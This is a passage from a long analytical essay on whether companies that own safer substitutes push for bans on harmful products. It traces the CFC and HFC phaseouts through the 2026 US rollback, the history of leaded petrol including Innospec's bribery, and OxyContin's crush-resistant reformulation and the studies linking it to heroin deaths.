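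DuPont then planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, before the law required it to. American carmakers objected that 140 million cars on the road would need CFCs for servicing, and they did not plan to introduce air conditioners that used HFC-134a until that year. The US government asked DuPont to continue production for another year, and DuPont agreed. By then DuPont was selling HFC-134a, so it had little reason to keep a competing product on the market. If the popular lesson is right, a firm that owns the substitute should try to stop early, as DuPont did, but DuPont did so only after a ban had made the substitute saleable.

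### Countries and producers with nothing to sell

If rich countries alone had stopped making CFCs, production could have moved elsewhere. China and India had not signed in 1987, and both expected to make many more refrigerators. The protocol gave countries a reason to join by barring members from trading CFCs with non-members. Andersen and colleagues note that these restrictions were effective from the start because almost every country with significant CFC production or use had signed.

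Multinational companies also contributed to developing countries' demand. In Thailand, 80% or 90% of the ozone-depleting solvents went into goods that multinationals made for export. Those companies pledged to stop using the solvents overseas within a year of stopping at home.

The London meeting added an inducement, the Multilateral Fund. It covers the "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching away from the controlled chemicals, for developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

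The fund later paid producers too. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC production by 2010, in yearly instalments that depended on verified cuts. Oye and Maxwell proposed this kind of compensation. The instalments gave recipients a reason to stay closed, but only until the last payment.

### The market the chemical makers lost

Producers had expected regulation to create a large market for new fluorinated chemicals. But Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to fluorinated ones. The other 85% had changed to a different kind of technology, contained and recycled what they used, or done without.

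Producers could have lost most of the uses and still kept most of their revenue. If 15% of applications meant roughly 15% of the old volume, and substitutes had kept selling at the projected five to ten times the price of CFCs, producers would have taken in 75% to 150% of their former revenue. Prices probably fell soon after several companies began making HFC-134a, but this estimate may help explain why producers could still support the treaty.

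Electronics was the biggest surprise. Manufacturers used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering, and the chemical industry had warned that it would be harder to replace than the refrigerants. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents in its specifications. But in 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced a cleaner derived from natural materials, and AT&T also developed a water-based process. Other firms stopped washing the boards altogether. Solder needs flux, which cleans the metal so that the joint will hold, but ordinary flux leaves a corrosive residue. "No-clean" soldering leaves a residue harmless enough to stay on the board. It was partly inspired by engineers at a Ford factory in São Paulo, who had made a less corrosive flux from local plants.

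Falkner says electronics firms changed quickly because the solvent was a tiny part of the value of the finished product, they did not depend on the chemical industry, and they were used to changing their processes. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The companies shared their methods through a cooperative that AT&T and Nortel had set up with the EPA, so none of them could charge much for the substitute. Even so, they had no reason to go back, because the new processes worked and they no longer had to buy the solvent. CFC-113 makers lost these customers whether or not they wanted to restrain themselves.

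Aerosol makers in Europe at first hoped for a substitute they could use with little change to their plants, and CFC producers offered them HCFC-22. Within two years Johnson Wax and others were advertising "ozone friendly" sprays, and the other companies felt unable to defend a propellant that still did some damage to the ozone layer. They switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which required new investment in the factories but then cost less than HCFCs.

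The chemical companies did best in refrigeration. Manufacturers of cooling equipment had worked closely with them for decades and waited for them to supply a replacement. The sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

Even here the producers lost one national market, Germany's. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons as the coolant, a design later called Greenfreeze. Germany's large manufacturers campaigned against it, then adopted it when customers began to prefer it. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market, which badly damaged the HFC plans of Hoechst, the German company that had led Europe's move away from CFCs.

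The design did not catch on in North America. Safety regulations effectively kept the flammable coolants out, and American manufacturers, who were already selling HFC-134a models as "CFC-free", did not want to change again. Large commercial systems, the biggest part of the refrigeration market, also stayed with HCFCs and HFCs. Falkner concludes that the chemical industry's strategy succeeded in refrigeration, although the industry never had the market to itself.

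### Producers defend HCFCs

HCFCs were the first replacements that producers had to defend, because they also deplete ozone. At the London meeting, producers argued that if governments banned HCFCs soon, nobody would invest in making them and customers would keep using CFCs. The argument had some merit, since an imperfect substitute can prevent more damage than a better one that arrives later. It also served the interests of companies with new HCFC plants. The meeting adopted only a voluntary aim of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible.

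Companies split over HCFCs according to what they had invested in. DuPont and the French firm Elf Atochem had expanded HCFC production and wanted to keep producing them. ICI had added no HCFC capacity and was trying to persuade its customers and the British government that they could move to HFCs early. European governments other than France began to press for tighter HCFC limits, while the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, resisted. At Copenhagen in 1992 the treaty's members made the HCFC phaseout binding, but the American delegation won permission for air conditioners in large buildings to use HCFCs until 2030. A compromise in 1995 set the phaseout at 2020, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment.

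Environmental groups wanted a phaseout by 2015. The protocol's technical panel had judged that date feasible but said it would impose unjustifiably high costs, because equipment already in use would still be working after 2015. Every machine that customers buy before a substitute is phased out therefore adds to the case for delay, because it will need a continued supply.

In 2007 governments brought the HCFC phaseout forward again, mainly for the sake of the climate. According to Stephen Andersen and colleagues, the existing schedule would already have protected the ozone layer. A team led by Guus Velders, which included Andersen and DuPont's Mack McFarland, had calculated that by 2010 the ozone treaty's restrictions would be keeping the equivalent of about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year out of the atmosphere. That was five to six times the reduction targeted by the Kyoto Protocol,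 the climate treaty then in force. The large producers had HFCs to sell in place of HCFCs, which probably made the change easier to accept.

### HFO patents and the fight over HFCs

HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat, in many cases more than a thousand times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. This ratio is called global warming potential (GWP). By the 2010s, Honeywell and DuPont had patented a newer generation of refrigerants, the HFOs. The HFO designed for car air conditioners has a GWP of about 4, roughly 1/350 that of the HFC it replaces. DuPont transferred its refrigerant business to a new company, Chemours, in 2015.

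That same year, the EPA barred some HFCs from uses such as aerosols, car air conditioners, shop refrigerators and foams. It relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that requires manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting substances with safe substitutes. Mexichem Fluor, which made one of the HFCs, sued, and Honeywell and Chemours joined the case on the EPA's side.

The dispute in *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* was over the meaning of "replace", according to a summary on JD Supra. The EPA argued that a manufacturer "replaces" an ozone-depleting substance every time it uses the substitute, so the agency could keep revising its list of acceptable substitutes. In August 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that replacement happens once. A company that had already moved from CFCs to HFCs had nothing left to replace, so the EPA could not use this section of the law to make it switch again.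 Honeywell and Chemours, which had the new product, defended the restriction and asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined, and the restriction failed because the EPA lacked the legal authority to impose it.

In 2016 governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. In June 2018 the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, whose members included Honeywell and Chemours, wrote to President Trump urging him to send the amendment to the Senate and promising "a head-start for American industry". DuPont had helped to organise the same lobby, under an earlier name, in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs.

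Trump did not submit the amendment, but in December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which gave the EPA the power the court had said it lacked. Environmental groups, industry and members of both parties supported the act. According to Courthouse News' *US Embarks on 85% Slash of Ubiquitous Super-Pollutant*, the rule that followed in 2021 phases down HFC supply by 85% over 15 years. The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), the equipment makers' association, had joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in petitioning for a phasedown. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

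Chemours wanted limits on the older chemicals, but it wanted customers to replace them with its own HFOs rather than with "natural" refrigerants such as propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide. In May 2017, while the Mexichem case was before the court, its chief executive met the head of the EPA, Scott Pruitt. Chemours had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs and asked the agency to help protect that investment, according to The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA*, which draws on the letter requesting the meeting. The company accepted that natural refrigerants might be preferable for some uses but described them as inefficient, costly to run and seriously unsafe. Some natural refrigerants are flammable, as are HFOs, but Keilly Witman, a consultant and former EPA employee, called the safety concerns greatly exaggerated.

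The natural refrigerants have global warming potentials between zero and four. Pure HFOs can match that, but companies often sell them blended with HFCs, and two blends that Chemours marketed as having low potential had values of 573 and 1,282. Natural refrigerants are also unpatented and cheap, which makes them attractive to buyers but leaves them with few advocates. Helena Molin Valdés, who headed a UN-hosted climate coalition, told The Intercept that they lack the industry backing HFOs have because their profit margins are low.

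Relying on owners of substitutes to drive restraint is a problem because their support for a restriction depends on how it affects their own product. Chemours favoured rules that would remove the chemicals its HFOs replaced, but it also sought help against chemicals that might replace its HFOs. If nobody can own the safest option, such a firm may slow its adoption even while helping to ban the most harmful one.

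The eventual switch to hydrocarbons in household refrigerators showed that the delay was avoidable. The EPA cleared the way for hydrocarbons in American models in 2018, more than 25 years after the first Greenfreeze. In 2021, AHRI expected home refrigerators to be almost entirely free of HFCs by the end of that year.

### The American rollback of 2026

The AIM Act shrinks the total quantity of HFCs that companies may make or import, and it lets the EPA restrict particular HFCs in new equipment. The EPA used the second power in a 2023 rule that set limits on global warming potential, many of them due to take effect in 2026 and 2027. Several industry groups petitioned or sued over the rule's requirements, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule*.

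In May 2026 the EPA relaxed its HFC rule, according to its fact sheet *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). Refrigerants in new supermarket systems had faced a global warming potential limit of 150 or 300, depending on the system's design. That limit is now 1,400 until 2032, when the earlier limits return. The limit for cold-storage warehouses is 700 over the same period, and contractors may install home air conditioners made before 2025 until stocks run out. The EPA argued that grocery stores could not have afforded compliant equipment and estimated that its changes would save $976 million by 2050. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*, reports that the analysis fully counted only the lower purchase price of the older systems.

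Many of the loudest objections came from business. John Hurst, the Alliance's director, complained of "punishing those companies that did invest" and said the delay would let foreign manufacturers keep selling old equipment. The Alliance and AHRI sued in June. In August they asked the court to speed up the case so that it might rule in 2027 (Cheuk 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Some others with products to sell disagreed with the two groups.

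| Party | Stake | Position on the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice Advanced Materials, spun off from Honeywell in 2025 | Makes HFC alternatives | Asked the EPA to keep as much of the old rule as possible and offered shorter extensions |
| Hillphoenix | Makes carbon dioxide systems for supermarkets; tripled staff at a Georgia factory | Opposed the delay |
| Lennox International | Makes cooling equipment; bought materials for the new models | Warned of cancelled orders and surplus stock |
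| HARDI, the distributors' association | Sells equipment and refrigerants | Opposed the supermarket changes but welcomed the relief for home air conditioners |
| Supermarket chains | Buy the equipment | Supported longer deadlines |
| Alta Refrigeration | Makes refrigeration equipment in Georgia | Sued for a larger rollback |

HARDI (2026) and two contractors' associations also challenged parts of the rule. *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) covers Alta's suit. Eighteen state attorneys general and New York City filed their own petition (Law360, *18 State AGs Sue EPA Over Hydrofluorocarbons Rollback*), and the NRDC filed another (Gray, 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*).

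The objectors' case rested on prices as well as stranded investment. The EPA had sustained demand for HFCs while the law continued to cut supply, so HFC prices should rise. Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline* gives HARDI's estimate of nearly $8 billion in extra refrigerant costs. HARDI is an interested party, but its figure is many times the savings the EPA projected. Scarcity would also benefit whoever holds the right to sell HFCs, and a limit of 1,400 lets supermarkets use blends that the old limits would have excluded, such as the Chemours product that scored 1,282. A refrigerant maker could therefore gain from the delay as well as lose by it. Equipment makers that had already rebuilt their production lines had a simpler interest in keeping the old deadlines.

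Companies that owned the substitutes were committed defenders of the 2023 rule, as Oye and Maxwell would predict, but they still lost at the agency. Its costs fell on supermarkets, which are large and organised, whereas the cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over many industries. The supply limits have held up better. Congress wrote them into a statute, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a refrigerant company's challenge to the statute, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*.

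### Europe turns to the HFOs

HFOs may now face restrictions in Europe too. The main HFO used as a car refrigerant breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in the environment and is extremely hard to remove from drinking water. Researchers are still studying the acid's long-term effects on people. The chemical structure that gives rise to the acid also places this HFO, and many HFCs, among the PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated compounds that the European Union is considering restricting as a group. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that a committee of the European Chemicals Agency adopted its final opinion on the proposal on 19 November 2026. The European Commission and the member states have yet to decide.

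Chemours has taken the same position as HCFC makers did in 1990. In a September press release, Chemours (2026) backed the car industry's request for a transition lasting beyond 2040. The European Partnership for Energy and the Environment, an industry group, would rather build on the EU's existing regulation of fluorinated gases by reducing leaks and recycling more, according to Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026). Environmental groups reply that the existing regulation was not designed for this problem. A study they commissioned, summarised in EEB's *Overlap is not duplication*, found that the regulation lets the EU keep using up to 40,000 tonnes of PFAS gases a year.

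Each fluorinated substitute improved on its predecessor in the respect that regulators cared about at the time, but each also had a drawback that somebody had pointed out early. Scientists warned in 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable, and people were already worried about HFCs' effect on global warming. The companies that owned each substitute helped speed the phaseout of its predecessor, then became the main obstacle to phasing out the substitute itself.

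### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for blowing insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it after 2006, so its atmospheric concentration should have been falling steadily. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The most likely explanation was that someone was making CFC-11 again.

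Finding the source took another year. Monitoring stations on the islands of Jeju, in Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues ran weather models backwards from those readings and found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. By then the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had gathered evidence that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 in foam, largely because it was cheaper than the legal HCFC.

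China's government inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their average for 2014 to 2018, and close to their level before the rise.

Patents on HFCs and HFOs did not prevent this violation. The companies that owned them had permanently stopped making CFC-11, but small producers with no stake in any substitute could still make it cheaply and find buyers. The Multilateral Fund's last payments for closing Chinese CFC plants were due by 2010, shortly before emissions began to rise, though the timing may be a coincidence. The treaty relied on governments to report their own production, and the violation did not appear in those reports. Air samples revealed it, after which Chinese enforcement stopped it. Data from the monitoring stations could account for only about half of the global increase, because large parts of the world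 were out of their range.

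## Leaded petrol: General Motors and the additive makers

General Motors (GM) helped create the leaded petrol business, sold its stake and later called for an end to lead in petrol. The companies still making the additive had the opposite interest and fought to keep it.

A petrol engine compresses fuel and air, then lights the mixture with a spark. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that higher compression gets more power from the same fuel but can also make the mixture ignite too soon, which is called "knock". A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a GM researcher whose team later invented CFCs, found that a little tetraethyl lead suppressed it.

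GM already knew of other remedies. According to Environmental History's *Timeline*, in 1920 Midgley ranked ethyl alcohol as the best antiknock fuel and benzene second. But lead was cheap and refiners needed very little of it. Sales contracts from 1924 treated three grams as equivalent to blending in 40% benzene. That August, GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation as equal partners to sell the additive. DuPont was one of the manufacturers and, according to Moore's *DuPont's Duplicity*, controlled GM at the time.

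Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* counts at least 19 deaths among the workers who first made the lead additive. A federal committee nevertheless found "no good grounds" for a ban in 1926. It asked for further study, but nobody did independent tests until the 1960s. By 1936 refiners were adding Ethyl's product to 90% of American petrol.

In 1962 GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl for $200 million to Albemarle Paper, a Virginia company one-eighteenth of Ethyl's size. A long and hostile history of the industry in Type Investigations (2000) could not establish why they sold. Ethyl's patents had expired in 1947, competitors had entered the market, and profits were flat in the late 1950s. The government was also forcing the du Pont family to sell its GM shares on antitrust grounds, so GM may have wanted to avoid further scrutiny. The sale does not count as restraint, because the new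 owners kept selling lead to the same customers.

GM turned against lead in January 1970, when its president, Edward Cole, announced that the company would fit catalytic converters to its cars from 1974 and urged refiners to take lead out of petrol. A converter passes exhaust over a thin layer of platinum, where carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form less harmful gases. Lead in the exhaust coats the platinum and stops it working, so GM could not rely on converters unless drivers could buy unleaded petrol wherever they went.

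Ethyl's authorised biographer later found it incongruous that GM, which had "fathered the additive", sold its share for many millions and then called for an end to the additive's use.

### Ethyl and DuPont in court

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 gave the EPA power over fuel additives. The agency first used this power to protect catalytic converters. In January 1973 it required most petrol stations to sell an unleaded grade and prohibited leaded fuel in cars with converters. "Many of the nation's oil companies" challenged the rule, as Judge J. Skelly Wright put it in 1974, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the requirement.

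Amoco, the first-named challenger, had itself sold lead-free premium petrol in the eastern and southern states since 1915, according to The Automobile and American Life (2016). It may have objected to particular terms of the rule more than to unleaded petrol itself. But Amoco already had the safer product, and the rule would have removed that distinction by making every large competitor sell one too.

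In November 1973 the EPA issued a second rule, this time on health grounds. It called for cutting lead to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon over five years. Ethyl, DuPont, two other additive makers and a refiners' association sued, and in December 1974 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside. The full court reversed that decision five to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

The law let the EPA restrict an additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Ethyl argued that this required proof of actual harm from the additive alone. Such proof would have been almost impossible, because people also absorb lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell where lead came from once it is in the blood. The court ruled that the EPA could act on a significant risk, since a town can be endangered by a hurricane that then misses it. The EPA could also count lead from petrol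 as an addition to what people were already absorbing.

The requirement to sell unleaded petrol took effect in July 1974, but the EPA postponed the health limits until October 1979. This fits Oye and Maxwell's view that rules do better when they benefit a powerful industry, since carmakers needed the first rule and had much less at stake in the second. But the difference in timing is weak evidence for their view, because proving that lead ruins a converter is also easier than proving that a given amount of it harms a child.

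### The phasedown and the refiners

Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, set out the American schedule.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Most stations must sell unleaded petrol; converter cars must have filler inlets that fit only unleaded nozzles |
| October 1979 | Average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon across all petrol, with a year at 0.8 for refiners that raised unleaded output and up to 2.65 for small refineries |
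| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol; refiners may trade lead rights |
| July 1983 | The 1.1-gram limit extends to the smallest refineries |
| 1985 | Refiners may save unused rights for later; the limit falls to 0.5 grams in July |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams |
| January 1988 | Trading and the use of saved rights end |
| January 1996 | Ban on lead in petrol for motor vehicles |

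The 1979 limit applied to the average across all of a refiner's petrol, leaded and unleaded, so a refiner whose output was half unleaded could put a full gram of lead in every leaded gallon and still average 0.5. The 1982 limits applied to leaded petrol alone, so selling more unleaded no longer helped a refiner meet them.

Refiners that removed lead had to find octane elsewhere. In the final phase, they replaced about two-thirds of the lost octane by changing how they processed crude oil, and about a third with other additives. Additive makers could not sell refiners most of what replaced lead, much as CFC producers could not sell electronics firms the methods that made washing circuit boards unnecessary. This may help explain why DuPont, which sued to keep lead in petrol and in 1982 asked the EPA to rescind every lead rule, took a different course on CFCs six years later.

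Refiners disagreed because their costs differed. About 60% of refineries counted as small, and these usually lacked the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. In 1979 the EPA let the smallest refineries use more than five times as much lead per gallon as it would soon allow large ones.

The Reagan administration announced a review of the lead limits in August 1981, and most of the industry wanted them removed. Several large refiners then changed their minds and asked the EPA to keep the limits and end the exemptions for small refineries. They had already paid for new equipment, and removing the limits would have given an advantage to competitors that had put off the expense. This fits Salop and Scheffman's argument that a firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, also gives this reason for the change but puts public opinion first. New blood tests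 were linking the fall in lead use to a fall in children's lead levels, and newspapers had reported that the head of the EPA told a visiting refiner she would not enforce the existing limits.

In October 1982 the EPA tightened its lead rules and let refineries that used less lead than their limit sell the difference to those that used more. Small refineries that could not afford new equipment could buy these rights and delay the expense, while large ones earned money from equipment they already owned. By mid-1987 traded rights covered more than half of the lead that refiners used. Small refiners still challenged the new rules in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1983, but won only a short extension of some deadlines.

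Even so, limits on refiners produced only about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones whose catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel. Converters probably shrank Ethyl's American market more than the health rule Ethyl fought in court.

MTBE, one of the main additives used to replace the octane that lead had provided, reduced smog and was fairly cheap to make. But by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country, as McGarity recounts in *MTBE*.

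### Octel and the last buyers

As the American market shrank, Ethyl sold more abroad. In the second half of 1979 its foreign sales of lead additives exceeded its domestic sales for the first time. It also expanded at various times into plastics, aluminium, medicines and life insurance. In 1995 lead additives still brought in 74% of its profit, but only 26% of its revenue, according to Type Investigations.

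By then Ethyl also had MMT, a manganese additive that raises octane without lead. It fought for the right to sell MMT in the United States and sued the Canadian government for banning it. Health officials had doubts about MMT too, but it was a substitute of a kind, and Ethyl still sold lead additives wherever they were legal. This counts against the claim that owning a substitute is enough for restraint.

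Associated Octel, a British company that had made tetraethyl lead since 1954, depended on it far more. The additive was 85% of Octel's business in 1996. By the mid-1990s its rivals had stopped production, and Octel had 90% of the market. No newcomer wanted to enter, because a new plant was expensive and lead was an environmental liability. Customers could not easily stop buying the additive, because converting a refinery was also expensive. Octel told investors that from 1989 to 1995 it had largely offset falling demand by raising prices.

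Octel advised developing countries that there was "no need to rush" to unleaded petrol. According to a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), the company, renamed Innospec in 2006, also routinely bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia from 2000 to 2007 to keep buying the additive. The complaint lists about $6.3 million in illicit payments and a further $2.9 million in promised payments. The related contracts brought in $176.7 million in revenue and $60.1 million in profit, a 34% margin on what the SEC called a "sunset product".

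Indonesia had planned to go lead-free in 2000 but did not convert until 2005. Sales there after the missed date came to 28,390 tons and $277 million, according to an internal company note excerpted by SEJ (2014), a journalists' society. Mondaq reports that when Innospec pleaded guilty in London in March 2010, it admitted that some of its payments were meant to delay Indonesia's ban. Bribery was probably not the only reason for the delay, but even a few months' delay would have been worth far more to the company than it paid.

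In Iraq, the threat to Innospec was a rival product, MMT. The oil ministry planned a field trial of MMT in 2006, and the SEC alleged that Innospec paid its agent $155,000 to make sure the trial failed. The agent later reported success "against all odds". Innospec had no replacement of its own to offer the ministry, so a workable substitute gave it a reason to obstruct the change.

The company agreed to pay $40.2 million to American and British authorities, of which $2.2 million concerned unrelated dealings with Cuba. The remaining $38 million was less than two-thirds of the profit on the tainted contracts. Because of the company's weak finances, the SEC waived most of what it could have reclaimed, according to its 2010 settlement notice. In August 2014 a London judge jailed the former chief executives Dennis Kerrison and Paul Jennings for four and two years respectively, and a regional sales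 director for 18 months, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Four sentenced for role in Innospec corruption* (2014). He gave a fourth man a suspended sentence. Kerrison's term was later reduced to three years, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*. The judge said that leaded petrol was doomed, but the Chester Chronicle also quotes him as calling it "profitable for a monopoly manufacturer".

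Campaigners counted 67 countries still selling leaded petrol in 2005 and possibly six in 2011. On 30 August 2021, the UN Environment Programme announced that no country still sold it for road vehicles. In most countries, the makers of the lead additive had sold it until governments stopped them.

### Whether GM would have moved without the law

GM, which had something else to sell, supported the limit on lead, and the additive makers, which depended on lead, resisted it. This seems to fit the popular lesson, but GM had no lead business left to give up in 1970. It was asking for limits on a product that other companies made and refiners would have to replace, which is easier to ask for than a limit on its own product.

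GM's own harmful product was car exhaust, and its record on exhaust was poor. Eugene Houdry, a petroleum engineer, announced a catalytic converter in 1950. In the mid-1950s the American carmakers secretly agreed to license pollution controls jointly and not to publicise any discovery unless all of them consented. The Justice Department sued them in January 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled that September, four months before Cole's speech. Few buyers would have paid extra for a converter, since it mostly cleans the air other people breathe.

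The law changed that, because once cars had to pass an emissions standard, GM needed the converter to keep selling them, and the converter required unleaded fuel. Cole presented the converter as GM's way of meeting then-pending clean-air laws, and a commentary in HuffPost argues that GM accepted it to avoid restrictions on the petrol engine. As with CFC substitutes, companies put serious effort into the alternative once they expected a rule.

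But the emissions standard does not explain why GM and Ethyl took opposite sides. It limited exhaust emissions and left companies to work out how to meet the limit. Ethyl's method, in 1975, was a "lead tolerant" converter, which carmakers did not adopt. Each company wanted to comply while still selling its main product, and only GM's method required unleaded petrol.

GM's sale of its stake in Ethyl may not have mattered much. The whole company sold for $200 million in 1962, and half of that was small compared with GM's car business. If GM had still owned its share in 1970, it would probably have fitted the converters despite the loss.

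## Medicines withdrawn for safety by firms with a patented successor

Purdue Pharma, Reckitt Benckiser and several makers of asthma inhalers had sold the medicines they later wanted off the market, and each had a patented replacement. GM, by contrast, had stopped selling the lead additive by the time it called for an end to lead in petrol.

American drug law gives a firm with a patented successor an unusual way to keep copies of its old medicine off the market. Under a 1984 statute, a company can usually sell a copy of an approved medicine without repeating the clinical trials if the copy has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form. Pharmacists then substitute the cheaper copy for the brand, and the brand's sales collapse. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve copies of a medicine that its maker withdrew for reasons of safety or effectiveness. In the invented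 example, a firm with a substitute earned 3 by withdrawing alone and 12 under a ban. A drug company that convinces the FDA its old product was unsafe can withdraw alone and still get much of the benefit of a ban.

Even without such a ruling, a company gains by moving patients to a new version before copies of the old one arrive, because pharmacists generally cannot fill a prescription for the new version with a copy of the old. Antitrust lawyers call this "product hopping".

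### OxyContin's crush-resistant tablet

OxyContin, which Purdue introduced in 1996, releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, so each tablet holds a large dose. People who crushed a tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the risk of addiction, in a settlement worth about $600 million. By 2010 the drug's sales exceeded $3 billion a year.

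In April 2010 the FDA approved a version of OxyContin containing a polymer that makes the tablet hard to crush and turns it to gel when wet. Purdue stopped shipping the original on 5 August, without public notice, and began shipping the new tablet four days later at the same price.

Several petitioners asked the FDA to decide whether Purdue had withdrawn the original, crushable tablet for reasons other than safety. If it had, other companies could copy the tablet once the patents allowed. Purdue Pharma (2012) argued in its own petition that the FDA could attribute the withdrawal to safety if it found only that Purdue had intended the replacement to have a better balance of risk and benefit, and had withdrawn the original for that reason. In March 2013 the company also asked the FDA to cancel the original's approval. In a letter quoted in FDA's *Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application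 for Oxycontin* (2013), Purdue argued that no labelling or safety programme could give the original, which it had sold for 14 years, a positive balance of risk and benefit.

Four weeks later, on 16 April 2013, the FDA ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original for safety reasons and that it would accept no generic copies. The original's patent protection expired the same day, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. RAPS (2013) also noted that rivals could still use a more expensive approval route in some cases.

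The FDA reasoned in *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013) that the original and new tablets relieve pain equally well, but the original is easier to abuse by snorting or injection. Laboratory tests showed that the new tablet resisted crushing and dissolving, and experienced drug users liked it less when they snorted it. Early data on actual abuse "suggest, but do not confirm" an improvement. The FDA concluded, without relying on Purdue's intentions, that the original's benefits "no longer" outweighed its risks.

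The original tablet had not changed. It became unacceptable partly because a safer version now existed, and the company that owned the safer version stood to gain from the ruling. A firm with a substitute can thus create part of the case for banning its own older product.

The timing gives mixed evidence about Purdue's motive. The company withdrew the original OxyContin nearly three years before the patents expired, when it had less need to block copies, and it must have expected to lose some sales to people who crushed the tablets. But it made its most sweeping statement about the original's dangers only in the last month of patent protection. It also already had a criminal conviction and good reason to fear more lawsuits.

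Endo, which made the opioid Opana ER, tried the same approach and failed. It had replaced its tablet with one meant to be harder to crush, but in 2013 the FDA found that Endo had not withdrawn the original for safety reasons. Generic versions of the original were already on sale, so a ruling for Endo would have forced other companies' products off the market. RAPS suggested that this might have led the FDA to apply a stricter standard, though the FDA did not give this as a reason. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to stop selling the replacement because people were injecting it and spreading HIV and hepatitis C.

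### Heroin deaths after 2010

Heroin deaths in the United States had changed little for a decade, but between 2010 and 2014 they more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Two teams of economists attributed most of the rise to the new OxyContin tablet, on the theory that people who could no longer crush their pills turned to heroin.

The difficulty in testing this is that the tablet changed everywhere at once, so no part of the country could serve as a control group. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states that had been more and less exposed to the change. They measured exposure by the share of people who told a national survey in 2004 to 2009 that they had misused OxyContin, which ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Their basic model was:

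heroin death rate in a state in a given year = a constant for the state + a constant for the year + δ × the state's earlier misuse rate

The state constant accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year constant for anything that affected the whole country. The model estimates a separate δ for each year, which measures how much faster or slower deaths had grown in high-misuse states since 2009. If the new tablet had no effect, δ should have stayed near zero.

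The association between OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths was near zero in every year before the change and rose sharply from 2011. In the preferred estimate, a state with one standard deviation more OxyContin misuse had 0.57 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, compared with an earlier average of about 1. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the increase, which counts against explanations based on broader opioid policies.

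To get a national figure, Alpert and colleagues used the model to predict how much heroin deaths would have risen between 2010 and 2013 in a state where nobody misused OxyContin. The predicted rise was 21%, compared with an actual national rise of 101%, so they attributed as much as 80% of the growth to the reformulation. But no state had a misuse rate of zero, so the prediction extrapolates beyond the data, and the 80% figure is best read as an upper estimate.

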